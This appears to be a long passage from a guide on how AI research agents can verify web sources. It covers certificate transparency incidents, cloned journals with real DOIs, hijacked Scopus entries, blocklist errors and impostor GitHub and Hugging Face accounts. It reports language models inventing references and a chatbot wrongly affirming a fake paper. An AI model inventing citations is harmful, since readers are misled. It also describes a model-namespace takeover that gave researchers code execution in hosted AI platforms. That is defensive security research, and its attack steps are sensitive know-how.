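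Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong IP addresses. They look like tests, because they also covered names such as `test1.hr` and `ssltest5`, most of them unregistered, and one sample names a fictional organisation, "TEST D.D." in Zagreb. An agent that relied on the organisation field would have been using text that nobody had verified.

Fina revoked the first certificate 33 minutes after issuing it, and four others within five minutes. The other seven stayed valid for about nine days to more than three months. All 12 were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed before anyone reported the problem.

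On 1 September 2025 someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on the discussion site Hacker News. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. A message on a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. The same day Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, set out which rules Fina appeared to have broken and listed three certificates that were still valid. Others in that discussion found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina had revoked all 12 by the next morning.

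Cloudflare admitted it should have noticed earlier. It runs a log and a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates for their domains, but the service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also owned too many names to review every alert by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

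Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's didn't. An attacker who succeeded could only have sent the victim to the wrong server for a website, and that server would still have needed a certificate for the website's own name.

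The discovery depended on luck. Most programs that look up domain names don't require timestamps, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked. A small publisher that doesn't monitor its names is even less likely than Cloudflare was to notice a certificate wrongly issued for them.

### When the fetch tool isn't a browser

A research agent's fetch tool may also be less strict than a browser. In October 2026 a researcher showed that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra had leaked. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that anyone with one of the keys could impersonate any website, because the certificates led to roots that all the major browsers trusted.

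The browsers blocked the certificates within days: Chrome and Firefox on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Chrome did so without a browser update, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Many other programs don't collect information about revoked certificates and kept trusting the stolen keys until someone updated their software. Those that needed a patch included Go, a programming language common on servers, and the Ubuntu operating system's certificate bundle.

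Fetch tools often run on software like this. If a tool doesn't require timestamps either, an attacker with a stolen key could make a certificate that never enters a log, so monitors wouldn't find it. The company that runs the tool can remove much of this risk by updating its root store promptly and requiring timestamps as browsers do, but the agent can't do either from inside a conversation.

### Searching the logs for lookalikes

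Besides helping to catch bad authorities, the logs can help find impostor sites. An impostor needs a certificate to run a working encrypted site, and the certificate puts the site's name on public record, sometimes before the site has any visitors. A monitor can extract the names from each new entry and run the comparisons from the previous section, such as edit distance and a search for embedded names. Certificates list full host names, so they can also reveal a trusted name in a subdomain, which a list of registered domains wouldn't show.

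Certificate transparency logs do not reveal every imitation. A certificate never contains a URL's path, so the logs cannot show a forged report at `filehost.example/northmoor`. A wildcard certificate for `*.filehost.example` covers `northmoor.filehost.example` without listing that name. Many services that host customers' pages work this way.

The main difficulty is the number of certificates. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* gives 10.94 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or about 120 million a day, based on Cloudflare Radar, a public statistics service. A monitor that wrongly flagged one entry in 10,000 would raise about 12,000 false alarms a day, which would take 200 hours to review at one minute each.

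Real lookalikes would be a small minority of the alarms. Mashood and Nabeel's data, described in the previous section, include about 750 attackers' domains a day that contain a popular name. Even if every one of them obtained a certificate and the monitor caught them all, they would make up only about one alarm in 17.

The 10.94 billion figure counts log entries, and most certificates appear twice, first as a precertificate and then in final form. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency* page, which presents the Radar data, covers only the logs the company monitors. Late entries raised the quarter's total to 11.4 billion. The third-quarter total was 17.98 billion, or about 195 million a day, but the number of final certificates had hardly changed from a year earlier. Most of the growth came from Cloudflare recording more precertificates.

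Sites renew their certificates every few months or more often, so the same names appear in the logs repeatedly. TechnologyChecker matched about 8.7 billion of the first quarter's entries to 64.3 million domains, or roughly 135 entries per domain. A monitor that examines each name only the first time it appears therefore has far less to review. A publisher that watches only for its own name has even less to review, unless the name is as short and common as "Nature".

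A research agent already has an address, so it can search the logs for that domain name and doesn't need to watch the stream.

### Static logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

Running a log became expensive as certificates multiplied. Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total during 2013, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Its logs of the original type each needed a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and running them cost nearly a million dollars a year. Downloading a whole log sometimes overloaded it. Limits on downloads protected the logs but slowed down the monitors, which weakened the system's main purpose. Some important logs also failed to add entries within the promised time.

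Newer logs, called static logs, store the tree as ordinary files that each hold 256 entries or hashes. A web server can send these files without any calculation, and other machines can keep copies. Static logs also add each entry before returning its timestamp, so they don't have to promise to add it later. Ristić reports that the first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 static logs supplied 39% of the entries in Cloudflare's data. Lower costs should bring in more operators, which would help because five organisations still held most of the world's entries in 2025.

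Certificates will soon need larger signatures that resist quantum computers. A signature today can take 64 bytes, while one under the new ML-DSA-44 standard takes 2,420. A certificate carries its issuer's signature and two signed timestamps, so every connection would need 7,260 bytes for these three signatures alone.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that avoids most of this. At present, an authority signs a certificate and then has it logged. Under the draft, the authority first adds the entry to its own public log, then signs a summary of the log's tree. Other organisations check the log and add their signatures. The certificate consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and those signatures. Clients that already have a recent summary can accept a shorter version without signatures.

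An authority therefore can't issue such a certificate without logging it, as Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) points out. A client that accepted only these certificates would be safe from unlogged ones like those Fina could have made. Someone would still have to check the log, and an impostor could still get a certificate for a lookalike domain.

The draft also lets operators delete long-expired entries to save space. That would shorten the record an agent could consult about a site's past, but it doesn't weaken protection against misissued certificates, since nobody can use an expired one.

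### The warnings of December 2026

These plans became urgent in December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the new US quantum-resistant standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name an algorithm or mention certificates.

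Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for certain types of key, including those on P-256, a very common elliptic curve, but accepted RSA and the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go language, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already recommended RSA and P-384.

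Valsorda's reading gained support the next day, when Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, also took the announcement as support in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), though nobody has confirmed what the discovery is. Hurst calculated that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. Most will expire before the deadline, and their replacements must come from authorities with other keys.

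If P-256 is weak enough for someone to work out a certificate authority's private key, the consequences would resemble those of the eMudhra leak. The attacker could forge a certificate for any site, including one whose real certificate uses a stronger algorithm, because clients accept certificates from any authority they trust. A publisher that replaced its own certificate would still be exposed until clients stopped trusting the weak keys.

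The logs might not expose such a forgery. Under the original transparency standard, logs sign their timestamps with P-256 or RSA keys. Someone who could break a log's P-256 key could sign a false timestamp for the forged certificate without ever submitting it to the log. Chrome's announcement covers the authorities' keys but doesn't mention the logs' keys.

All this is conditional, and no one has reported a certificate forged this way. As of December 2026, a certificate is still good evidence that a connection reaches the intended server. An impostor who can register a lookalike domain for a few dollars has little reason to attempt a rare mathematical attack. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets early February 2027 as the target for offering the replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare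 are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare plans to issue them from early 2027 through its own certificate authority.

The transition may confuse agents for a while. After 15 March, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site that still depends on a P-256 authority. A site that triggers this warning is more likely to be a neglected small journal than an impostor.

### What an agent can read from a certificate or log

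Most agents never see a website's certificate, but a developer could have the fetch tool report the names, organisation, issuer and dates on it. If an agent's tools can open public services such as crt.sh, which the certificate authority Sectigo maintains, it can also search certificate transparency logs. The results vary in how strong they are as evidence.

| What the agent finds | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
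|---|---|---|
| The publisher's known domain and an unfamiliar one on the same certificate | One operator controls both | A hosting company put several customers on one certificate |
| An organisation's name | The authority verified a legal entity | Another entity has the same name, or the authority was careless |
| No certificate before last year, on a site with a ten-year archive | The site is newer than it claims | The journal moved, or its old site had no encryption |
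| A long gap, then certificates from a different authority | The domain has a new holder | The publisher changed its host |
| An expired certificate | Neglect | An abandoned site that someone may soon capture |

The first clue is the most useful for a publisher with several domains. Each name on a certificate should have passed its own check, so an outsider normally can't add `northmoor.example` to a certificate for a lookalike domain. Cloudflare's resolver certificate, for example, covers both `cloudflare-dns.com` and `one.one.one.one`, which look unrelated.

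A certificate issued last week doesn't show how old a site is, because most sites renew their certificates automatically. The site's first entry in the logs is better evidence of its age, but Chrome has required logging for all new certificates only since 2018, so an older site's record may start after the site launched.

For a subdomain such as `data.northmoor.example`, the agent can compare the log entries with those for the institute's main site. If a subdomain had no new certificate for two years and then received one from an authority that the institute has never used, an outsider may have claimed an abandoned server. The agent would then have good reason to look for the survey on the main site before citing it.

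Expired domains are harder to check because a new holder may take over within weeks, as impostors did with the *Russian Law Journal*'s domain. The new holder's first certificate can then look like a routine renewal, especially if it comes from the same free certificate authority that the journal used.

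## Checking papers against DOI, ISSN and journal index records

A certificate shows which domain a page came from, but not whether a journal published the paper on it. To check that, an agent can look up the paper's DOI record and the journal's ISSN and index records. These lookups are quick and often free. Crossref, an agency where scholarly publishers register DOIs, runs a public API that receives over two billion calls a month, according to its *Good infrastructure is patient work* (2026). But publishers write their own DOI records, and an impostor can register as a publisher.

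### What a DOI record contains

The DOI `10.1201/9781003455332` has the prefix `10.1201`, and the publisher that holds that prefix chooses everything after the slash. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) counts 12 registration agencies and gives the format as the number 10, a full stop, a number from 1000 to 99999, a slash and a suffix. A string such as `10.123/abc` can't be a DOI because the number after the full stop has only three digits.

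To register a DOI, the publisher sends the agency the item's title, authors, publication date and current web address. When someone enters the DOI after `https://doi.org/`, the server looks up the stored address and redirects them to it. The example above leads to the page for the book *Yak Milk*. If the publisher moves its website, it updates the address in the record and the DOI stays the same.

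Crossref, a DOI registration agency, checks whether another member has already registered an applicant's journals, but it doesn't assess what members publish. Crossref (2026) describes a DOI as "not a mark of quality or endorsement". A DOI record confirms that someone published an item and identifies the organisation responsible for it.

Various services supply publishers with strings that look like DOIs but have no DOI record, and some run sites with names close to `doi.org` where these strings seem to work. Some web pages also display a plausible DOI but link it directly to the page the publisher wants people to see. An agent that follows such a link will wrongly record the DOI as resolved. Agents should instead copy the text of the DOI and look it up on the real `doi.org` or through a DOI registration agency.

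A DOI that fails this test isn't necessarily fraudulent. Some publishing software assigns DOIs automatically without registering them, and a publisher that owes Crossref fees may be unable to register its DOIs. A real DOI can also lead to the wrong site. Crossref mentions some that open a gambling site because the publisher hasn't updated the address. An expired domain could easily cause this, and if the domain's new owner ran an imitation journal there, the genuine DOI would send readers to it.

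### What an ISSN identifies

An ISSN record links a number to a serial's "key title", a standardised name that distinguishes it from other serials. Print and online editions usually have separate numbers. The record doesn't certify the journal's quality or establish who legally owns it.

The last character of an ISSN is a check digit, which catches typing errors. To test a number, a program multiplies the first seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, adds the results and then adds the check digit. The total must be divisible by 11. (An X in the last place stands for 10.) Springer Nature's *Journal of Scientific Computing* has the ISSN 0885-7474:

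0×8 + 8×7 + 8×6 + 5×5 + 7×4 + 4×3 + 7×2 + 4 = 187 = 17 × 11

A website at `jscglobal.org` used the same journal title with the ISSN 1524-2560:

1×8 + 5×7 + 2×6 + 4×5 + 2×4 + 5×3 + 6×2 + 0 = 110 = 10 × 11

Both ISSNs have valid check digits. But Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, couldn't find the second ISSN in Crossref or in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and concluded that the site was a clone. Anyone can calculate a valid check digit, so the agent has to look the number up.

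Most hijackers reuse the real journal's ISSN. Florath examined the 455 cases then in the Hijacked Journal Checker, the public list described earlier. In 370 of them the clone used the same ISSN as the real journal, and in another 65 the numbers overlapped. Six clones had a different ISSN, and the list gave none for the other 14. An agent that looks up a typical clone's ISSN will therefore find a genuine record for the real journal. The agent can still use that record to find the journal's real title and publisher and compare them with the page.

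### Thirteen clones with real DOIs

The 2024 clones of large publishers' journals, mentioned earlier, are a good test of these checks because their papers had properly registered DOIs. The company behind the DOIs called itself "Springer Global Publication" and had no connection with Springer Nature. It had joined Crossref and received the prefix 10.70706.

Retraction Watch learned of the scheme from William Black, who runs a platform for data on scholarly publishing. A search of Crossref's records found 13 journals with DOIs assigned by the company. Eight had the titles of Elsevier journals, two had the titles of Springer journals, and three imitated journals from the American Medical Association and two other societies. The cloned Elsevier pages were at `sciencedirects.com`, which adds one letter to Elsevier's `sciencedirect.com`. Others were at `springer.uk.com`, `springer.nyc` and `jamanetwork.international`.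 The pages closely matched the design of the originals, including the cookie pop-ups. The papers seemed to reuse content from elsewhere.

The company's domain and `sciencedirects.com` dated from 18 September 2024, and `springer.uk.com` from 11 November. The company also advertised help with finding someone to write a paper and with managing its peer review. These services are typical of paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

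Suppose an agent finds two papers on cloned journal pages. The paper on the cloned page of *Language Sciences*, an Elsevier title, has the DOI `10.70706/j.langsci.2025.93178`. The paper on the cloned page of Springer's *Educational Technology Research and Development* has the DOI `10.70706/s11423-024-13693-0`.

Both DOIs have a valid format and look familiar because they contain "j.langsci" and "s11423", which also appear in genuine DOIs for these two journals. But the genuine DOIs begin with Elsevier's prefix, 10.1016, and Springer's, 10.1007. The company could copy the rest because each member chooses its own suffixes.

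Resolving the DOIs doesn't expose the clones either, because the company that registered the DOIs also chose the addresses they led to. An agent that compared the address in the DOI record with the address of the page would be comparing two addresses that the company controlled. This test works well against a clone that prints a genuine paper's DOI, since that DOI leads to the real journal's site.

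The first useful clue is the DOI prefix, which belongs to neither Elsevier nor Springer, though an unexpected prefix can have an innocent explanation. The ISSN probably wouldn't help, because most clones use the real journal's ISSN, though Retraction Watch doesn't report which numbers these clones displayed.

The next thing to check is the publisher's name in the DOI record. For *Language Sciences*, the name is plainly wrong because Elsevier publishes that journal, not a company with "Springer" in its name. For the education journal, a program that only looks for the word "Springer" would accept the name. An exact comparison would reject it, but might also reject genuine records that give Springer's name in another form.

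Finally, the agent can compare the page's domain with the original journal's, and both clones fail this check. `springer.uk.com` needs care because `uk.com` is a public suffix, so the registrable domain is the full `springer.uk.com`, which doesn't belong to Springer.

| Check | Cloned *Language Sciences* | Cloned *Educational Technology Research and Development* |
|---|---|---|
| DOI format | Passes | Passes |
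| DOI resolves | Passes | Passes |
| Address in the record matches the page | Passes | Passes |
| Prefix holder | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| ISSN | Passes if copied from the original | Passes if copied from the original |
| Publisher's name | Fails | Passes a loose comparison, fails an exact one |
| Domain of the original | Fails | Fails |

For the domain check, the agent needs to know the original journal's domain. If it doesn't, it can search Crossref for the journal's title or ISSN and see where older papers' DOIs lead. Crossref's staff also use existing DOI records to identify a publisher's website when they need to confirm an announcement on it, according to Crossref's *Transferring responsibility for titles and DOIs*.

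A search by title may also return two journals with the same name but different publishers. The *Hijacked Journal Detection Toolbox* (cnsodano, 2025) is a free web page that searches Crossref's data for such duplicates. It shows at most 30 results and can miss duplicates of journals whose titles are common words, such as *Science*. It also can't find journals that register DOIs elsewhere or not at all. Legitimate journals sometimes share a name, so a duplicate is a reason to compare domains and ISSNs.

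*Company linked to cloned journals of major publishers denies cloning journals* reports that when Retraction Watch asked about the clones, the company deleted the descriptions of its services and the links to the papers, then denied running any journals. The company said it only supplied DOIs for "assignments, research papers, and various other digital content" and that its clients were responsible for the pages. But its website had listed 16 journals as its publications, including *JAMA Ophthalmology*. When shown a list of the DOIs, the company conceded that there were problems and offered to retract or correct records.

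Crossref told Retraction Watch that it would "investigate and take action". Readers later noticed an "account suspended" page on the company's website. That page doesn't show that Crossref suspended the company's membership, and Retraction Watch didn't report that it did in either of its articles.

### Why a prefix can mislead

An agent could have caught all 13 clones with a list of large publishers' DOI prefixes. But the same list would reject many genuine papers, because journals often move between publishers and a DOI's prefix never changes.

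Crossref gives an example in which a journal's old publisher has the prefix 10.1234 and the new one has 10.5678. An article published before the move keeps its DOI, `10.1234/abcd`, and later articles get DOIs that begin with 10.5678. The new publisher also takes control of the old records. It can redirect `10.1234/abcd` to its own website, and the record lists it as the publisher. One journal can therefore have two prefixes, the older of which belongs to a company that no longer publishes it.

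If one publisher buys another, Crossref can transfer the whole DOI prefix. Sometimes the old publisher keeps the back issues and the new one takes only future articles, so two organisations control different records for one journal. Amsterdam University Press' *how to take over a title from another publisher?* explains that if an outside platform hosts a journal and registers its DOIs, Crossref records the platform as the title's owner even when the press owns the journal.

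The publisher's name in the record is therefore better evidence than the prefix, because it should change when the journal changes hands. An agent that finds an unfamiliar prefix can look at the journal's earlier papers. After an ordinary transfer, the new publisher's name should appear on both old and new records, and old DOIs should lead to the same site as recent ones. The company behind the clones had no control over Elsevier's records, so genuine back issues of *Language Sciences* would still lead to `sciencedirect.com`.

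This comparison fails if the two publishers have split the journal between them, or if the new publisher hasn't updated the old addresses. In those cases, a notice on the old publisher's site can confirm the move.

### Who owns a journal title

Crossref's records show which member controls a title in its system, and that member isn't always the legal owner. The first member to register a paper for a journal becomes the title's "owning member". According to Crossref's *Title ownership dispute resolution*, only that member can then create new DOIs for the title unless Crossref transfers it.

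In principle, this protects a journal that already has DOIs. It gives less protection to journals that have never registered any, such as the old print-only titles that hijackers like. The terms forbid members to register content they have no rights to, but members can freely add titles that aren't yet in the system. An impostor who joined first could therefore become the owning member for someone else's journal.

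Crossref's protection against duplicate titles also depends on how its system recognises a title. It blocks a second member from registering content for "exactly the same title", but different journals may share a name if their ISSNs and key titles differ. Despite these rules, a member registered papers under the names of well-known journals using the DOI prefix 10.70706. Retraction Watch doesn't explain how the company did this.

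#### *Profesional de la Información*

A DOI record can become misleading even when no one has cloned the journal, as with the Spanish journal *Profesional de la Información*. Martín-Martín reported in a 2025 post on Crossref's forum, *Concerns regarding stealth journal transfers and DOI mismanagement*, that the journal's publisher, Ediciones Profesionales de la Información, had sold it in late 2023. A mailing-list announcement described the buyer as a new division of the English publisher OAText, but later calls for papers named Oxbridge Publishing House. The journal's website didn't clearly identify any owner.

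A year and a half after the sale, new papers were still getting DOIs under the former publisher's prefix, 10.3145, and Crossref still listed that company as the publisher. Two of these papers had completely different titles in Crossref's records and on the journal's site. The site had also lost all papers published before 2007, so their DOIs no longer worked.

Martín-Martín, who studies scholarly communication at the University of Granada, thought it plausible that someone was deliberately keeping the ownership unclear. He didn't prove this, and he acknowledged that a journal's owner may pay another company to register its DOIs. Crossref replied that it acts on members' requests but can't monitor who is currently responsible for a title, and said it would ask the former publisher.

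An agent would have found nothing wrong with most of these papers, because the DOI prefix, publisher's name, ISSN and domain were the same as before the sale. The papers did appear in the journal, but the record named a publisher that had reportedly sold it. Where ownership matters, an agent should write that a paper "appeared in *Profesional de la Información*" and leave out the publisher's name.

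The journal was one of 36 that Martín-Martín and a colleague had linked to publishers that quietly buy established titles. Many of these journals began printing unregistered DOIs after the sale, and some of those DOIs had spread to Scopus and Web of Science. A few papers displayed working DOIs that belonged to unrelated documents on Zenodo, a public repository. An agent that tested only whether those DOIs resolved would have accepted them, so agents should also compare the title and authors in the DOI record with those on the page.

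#### How Crossref handles disputes

Crossref won't transfer a title just because someone says they own it, since "there is no way to confirm who is the definitive owner of a title", according to its draft Member Practices. It needs permission from the member that controls the title in its system. According to Crossref's *I'm an editor-in-chief; why can't I request a title transfer* (2024), even a journal's editor-in-chief can't give that permission unless they are a listed contact on the member's account, because Crossref has no other way to tell whether the person emailing has the authority to decide.

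If two members claim the same journal, Crossref writes to the one that controls it. If that member doesn't reply within 10 working days, Crossref gives the title and its existing records to the challenger. If the member objects, the two must settle the matter themselves or go to court. After 90 days, the challenger can ask Crossref to stop all parties from registering new papers for the title.

The 10-day rule makes sense for a real owner whose former publisher has vanished. It could also help an impostor claim a closed journal, because there may be nobody left to answer. The policy mentions a review of outside evidence only for titles held by a member that Crossref has already expelled. There is no public report of anyone hijacking a journal this way, and an impostor would first have to become a member. If one succeeded, DOIs that had been reliable for years could start leading to a different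 site.

#### The draft Member Practices

Crossref's terms have long allowed it to expel members for fraudulent use of metadata or identifiers. They were less clear about members' other conduct, according to Crossref's *Member Practices Working Group*. In July 2025 Crossref changed its terms to require members to comply with a separate set of practices. A working group that included publishers, research integrity specialists and a representative of the ISSN organisation then helped draft those practices.

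The draft addresses much of what happened with 10.70706. It forbids members from registering DOIs for hijacked or cloned journals, and it makes a publisher acting on someone else's behalf responsible for checking that a title isn't a clone. Members may not resell DOI registration, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying it only supplied identifiers to clients. It also recommends that members include ISSNs in their journal records, and it treats a pattern of omitting them as a possible attempt to hide a title's identity.

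Crossref says it still can't get involved in individual breaches, though it may suspend or expel a member for deception, systematic problems or a failure to improve. Eve (2026), who researches scholarly publishing, responded to the limit on individual breaches with "so all a bit pointless, really, isn't it?" He also objected that the draft didn't cover digital preservation, which he thinks DOIs need in order to persist. His first criticism leaves out Crossref's power to expel members, but an agent can't assume Crossref will have removed a clone before the agent reads it.

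The consultation closed on 9 October 2026. Crossref planned to send a final version of the practices to its board and publish it in December. As of 20 November, Crossref had not announced board approval in its latest blog posts, so an agent shouldn't assume that the practices are in force.

### Hijacked journals in Scopus

A journal included in a large index is usually real, but the index may have connected it to a clone. Agents often treat inclusion as independent confirmation that the journal is real.

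Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, compared known lists of hijacked journals with Elsevier's Scopus database and found that at least 67 had entered it since 2013. In 33 cases, Scopus had indexed papers from the clone under the real journal's name. In another 23, the homepage link in the journal's Scopus profile led to the clone. The remaining 11 had both problems.

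For the 44 journals with unauthorised papers, an agent that searched Scopus for one of those papers would have found it listed as the real journal's work. For the 34 with a bad homepage link, an agent that relied on Scopus for the journal's domain would have got the impostor's, then rejected the genuine site as a fake.

By September 2023, 41 of the 67 hijacked journals that Abalkina counted were still affecting Scopus. That is roughly one for every 740 of the 30,294 active titles in the October 2024 Scopus list that Florath used. The true share is higher, because Abalkina could count only known hijackings. The risk is also greater for niche journals, which hijackers prefer.

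If Scopus removed homepage links from its journal profiles, agents could no longer get a false address there. But the unauthorised papers would remain, and agents would lose a convenient place to look up thousands of correct addresses.

Errors in Scopus also spread to other databases. Abalkina traced papers from hijacked journals into ORCID, a registry where researchers list their work, and into the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database. An agent might find the same paper in all three and count three confirmations, when two of the records are copies of the first. It should check where a database gets its records before it treats agreement as evidence. DOI records from the journal's established publisher are more independent of Scopus, because the publisher registers them.

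### Blocklists and mistaken identity

An agent can also check a journal against blocklists, which name journals that someone considers unreliable. Many of these lists cover predatory journals, which are bad but can still be the publications they claim to be. In a hijacking, an impostor imitates a real journal, which may be excellent.

Florath tested how well such lists work in bulk by running his program Aletheia-Probe on the bibliographies of 167,727 papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv in 2025. The program looked up the journals and conferences in 22 sources, including nine lists of predatory publications, eight lists of legitimate ones and three databases whose data it analysed for warning signs. A reference counted as strictly predatory if at least one predatory list named the journal and the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it.

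The program first labelled 2,723 references this way. Florath then compared the references' ISSNs with those of the accused journals. In 534 cases, or 19.6%, they didn't match, which suggests that the list meant a different publication with the same name. Half of the references had no ISSN and couldn't be tested. Among those that had one, 39.4% didn't match. After Florath removed the faulty evidence, 2,197 references kept the label.

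These figures are approximate. In 488 of the 534 cases, the stored record had no ISSN, so Florath inferred the mismatch from the fact that the reference's ISSN belonged to another record with the same name. A few apparent mismatches were only the print and online ISSNs of the same journal. The untested half probably includes more cases of mistaken identity, but nobody knows how many.

For example, a list kept by Algeria's research directorate includes a *Journal of Scientific Computing* at `jscglobal.org`, the apparent clone whose ISSN looks unregistered. The program matched journals to the list by name, so 1,719 references to Springer Nature's journal matched that entry. The ISSNs or DOIs in the references showed that they all cited the real journal. At least seven other sources supported the real journal and outweighed the list, so these references never received the strict label. An agent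 that relied on the Algerian list alone would have rejected them all.

The lists also disagree with one another. Florath removed each list's vote in turn and checked how often the remaining sources still classified that list's journals as predatory. The result was 98.0% for one list of publishers, 63.6% for the widely used Beall's List, 19.8% for the Algerian list and zero for three small ones. A list with a low figure could still be right, because the other sources may not cover the same journals, and several mostly record whether a journal is indexed, not whether it has good editors.

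Requiring two votes against a journal made matters worse. This rule flagged 13,396 references, about six times as many as the program's own method, because it left out evidence in a journal's favour.

Matching names is also a problem with lists of legitimate journals. About 26% of the cited references had no confident match. Many of these cited famous publications by abbreviated names, such as "Phys. Rev. Lett." for *Physical Review Letters*. Florath has collected more than 170 ways of writing the name of one AI conference, AAAI. An agent that rejected every journal it couldn't find by name would lose many good sources.

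ISSNs prevent many of these mistakes, but they don't help with hijacked journals. The clone usually has the same name and ISSN as the original, so a blocklist that used either would block both. Florath found 573 references to journals on a list of hijacked titles but left them out of his totals, because having its identity stolen doesn't make a journal predatory. A blocklist of clones needs to match the domain of the page the agent is reading. Retraction Watch's table of the 13 clones, for example, gives each false domain next to the real one.

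### Index entries for papers that don't exist

An index can contain an entry for a paper that nobody ever wrote. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar can't match a reference in a paper's bibliography to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. The entry has "[CITATION]" before the title and usually no link to a text. Many such entries are for real works that aren't online, such as old printed books, but others come from mistaken or invented references.

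Tay, a librarian, describes a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so people may have created the error by mixing up two real works or copying a faulty reference. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, the answer was that it existed, but the web page given as the source only cited it. A paid version sometimes found a post showing that the paper was fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

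Language models have made the problem much larger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Typing errors and database gaps had always left some references unmatched, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models were widely used. They estimated that papers added to the collections in 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Their data ended in August, so this figure assumes the trend continued through December.

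Editors and moderators catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references were still there. They also found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that didn't lead to any real publication but already appeared in other papers' bibliographies.

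The researchers accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. A fake that had been cited widely enough would pass, which is one reason to think their estimate is too low. A research agent makes the same mistake if it treats citations as proof that a work exists, and a fake will look more convincing to it as more papers cite it.

According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many AI research tools search, don't seem to create entries from unmatched references. They can still attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, which inflates the real paper's citation count. Invented references may also name real researchers, and in the arXiv data those researchers tended to have more publications and citations than usual.

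An agent should look for the document itself, or at least for a record that a publisher created. If it finds only a title, authors and a citation count, it should treat the paper as unconfirmed. It can search the journal's own site for the volume and pages in the reference. If the paper was invented, those pages often contain a different article.

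## Verifying code, model and preprint repositories

Research agents also cite code on GitHub, AI models on Hugging Face and preprints on arXiv, a server for papers that often haven't been through peer review. Each site hosts many authors under one domain, so an agent has to check the account as well as the domain.

Suppose the Northmoor Institute publishes the software behind its groundwater survey at `github.com/northmoor/aquifer`. Anyone can open an account called `northmoor-lab` and upload a copy to `github.com/northmoor-lab/aquifer`. The README file, which GitHub displays as the project's front page, will still name the institute and its staff, even if the copier has altered the data. Most copies aren't meant to deceive, since developers routinely copy public projects to work on them. GitHub labels copies made with its "fork" button, but not copies that someone downloaded and re-uploaded.

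Attackers can impersonate publishers of AI models in the same way. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes impostors who register Hugging Face organisation names that resemble or exactly match those of known organisations.

### Abandoned account names

An account name can also pass to a new owner. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name, as in `northmoor/aquifer-model`. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again.

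Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested whether someone could replace a model by registering its author's deleted account name. They did the work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run models from Hugging Face and marks those it has verified. The researchers found marked models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the account names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name. Vertex AI then ran their model instead, and code hidden in it gave them access to the environment where it was running. The method also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

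Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. But Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that fetch models under names an outsider could register.

A takeover is harder to notice if the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so old links keep working. If an outsider then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the links lead to the outsider's model. An agent that follows such a redirect should cite the new address, because an outsider could later take over the old one.

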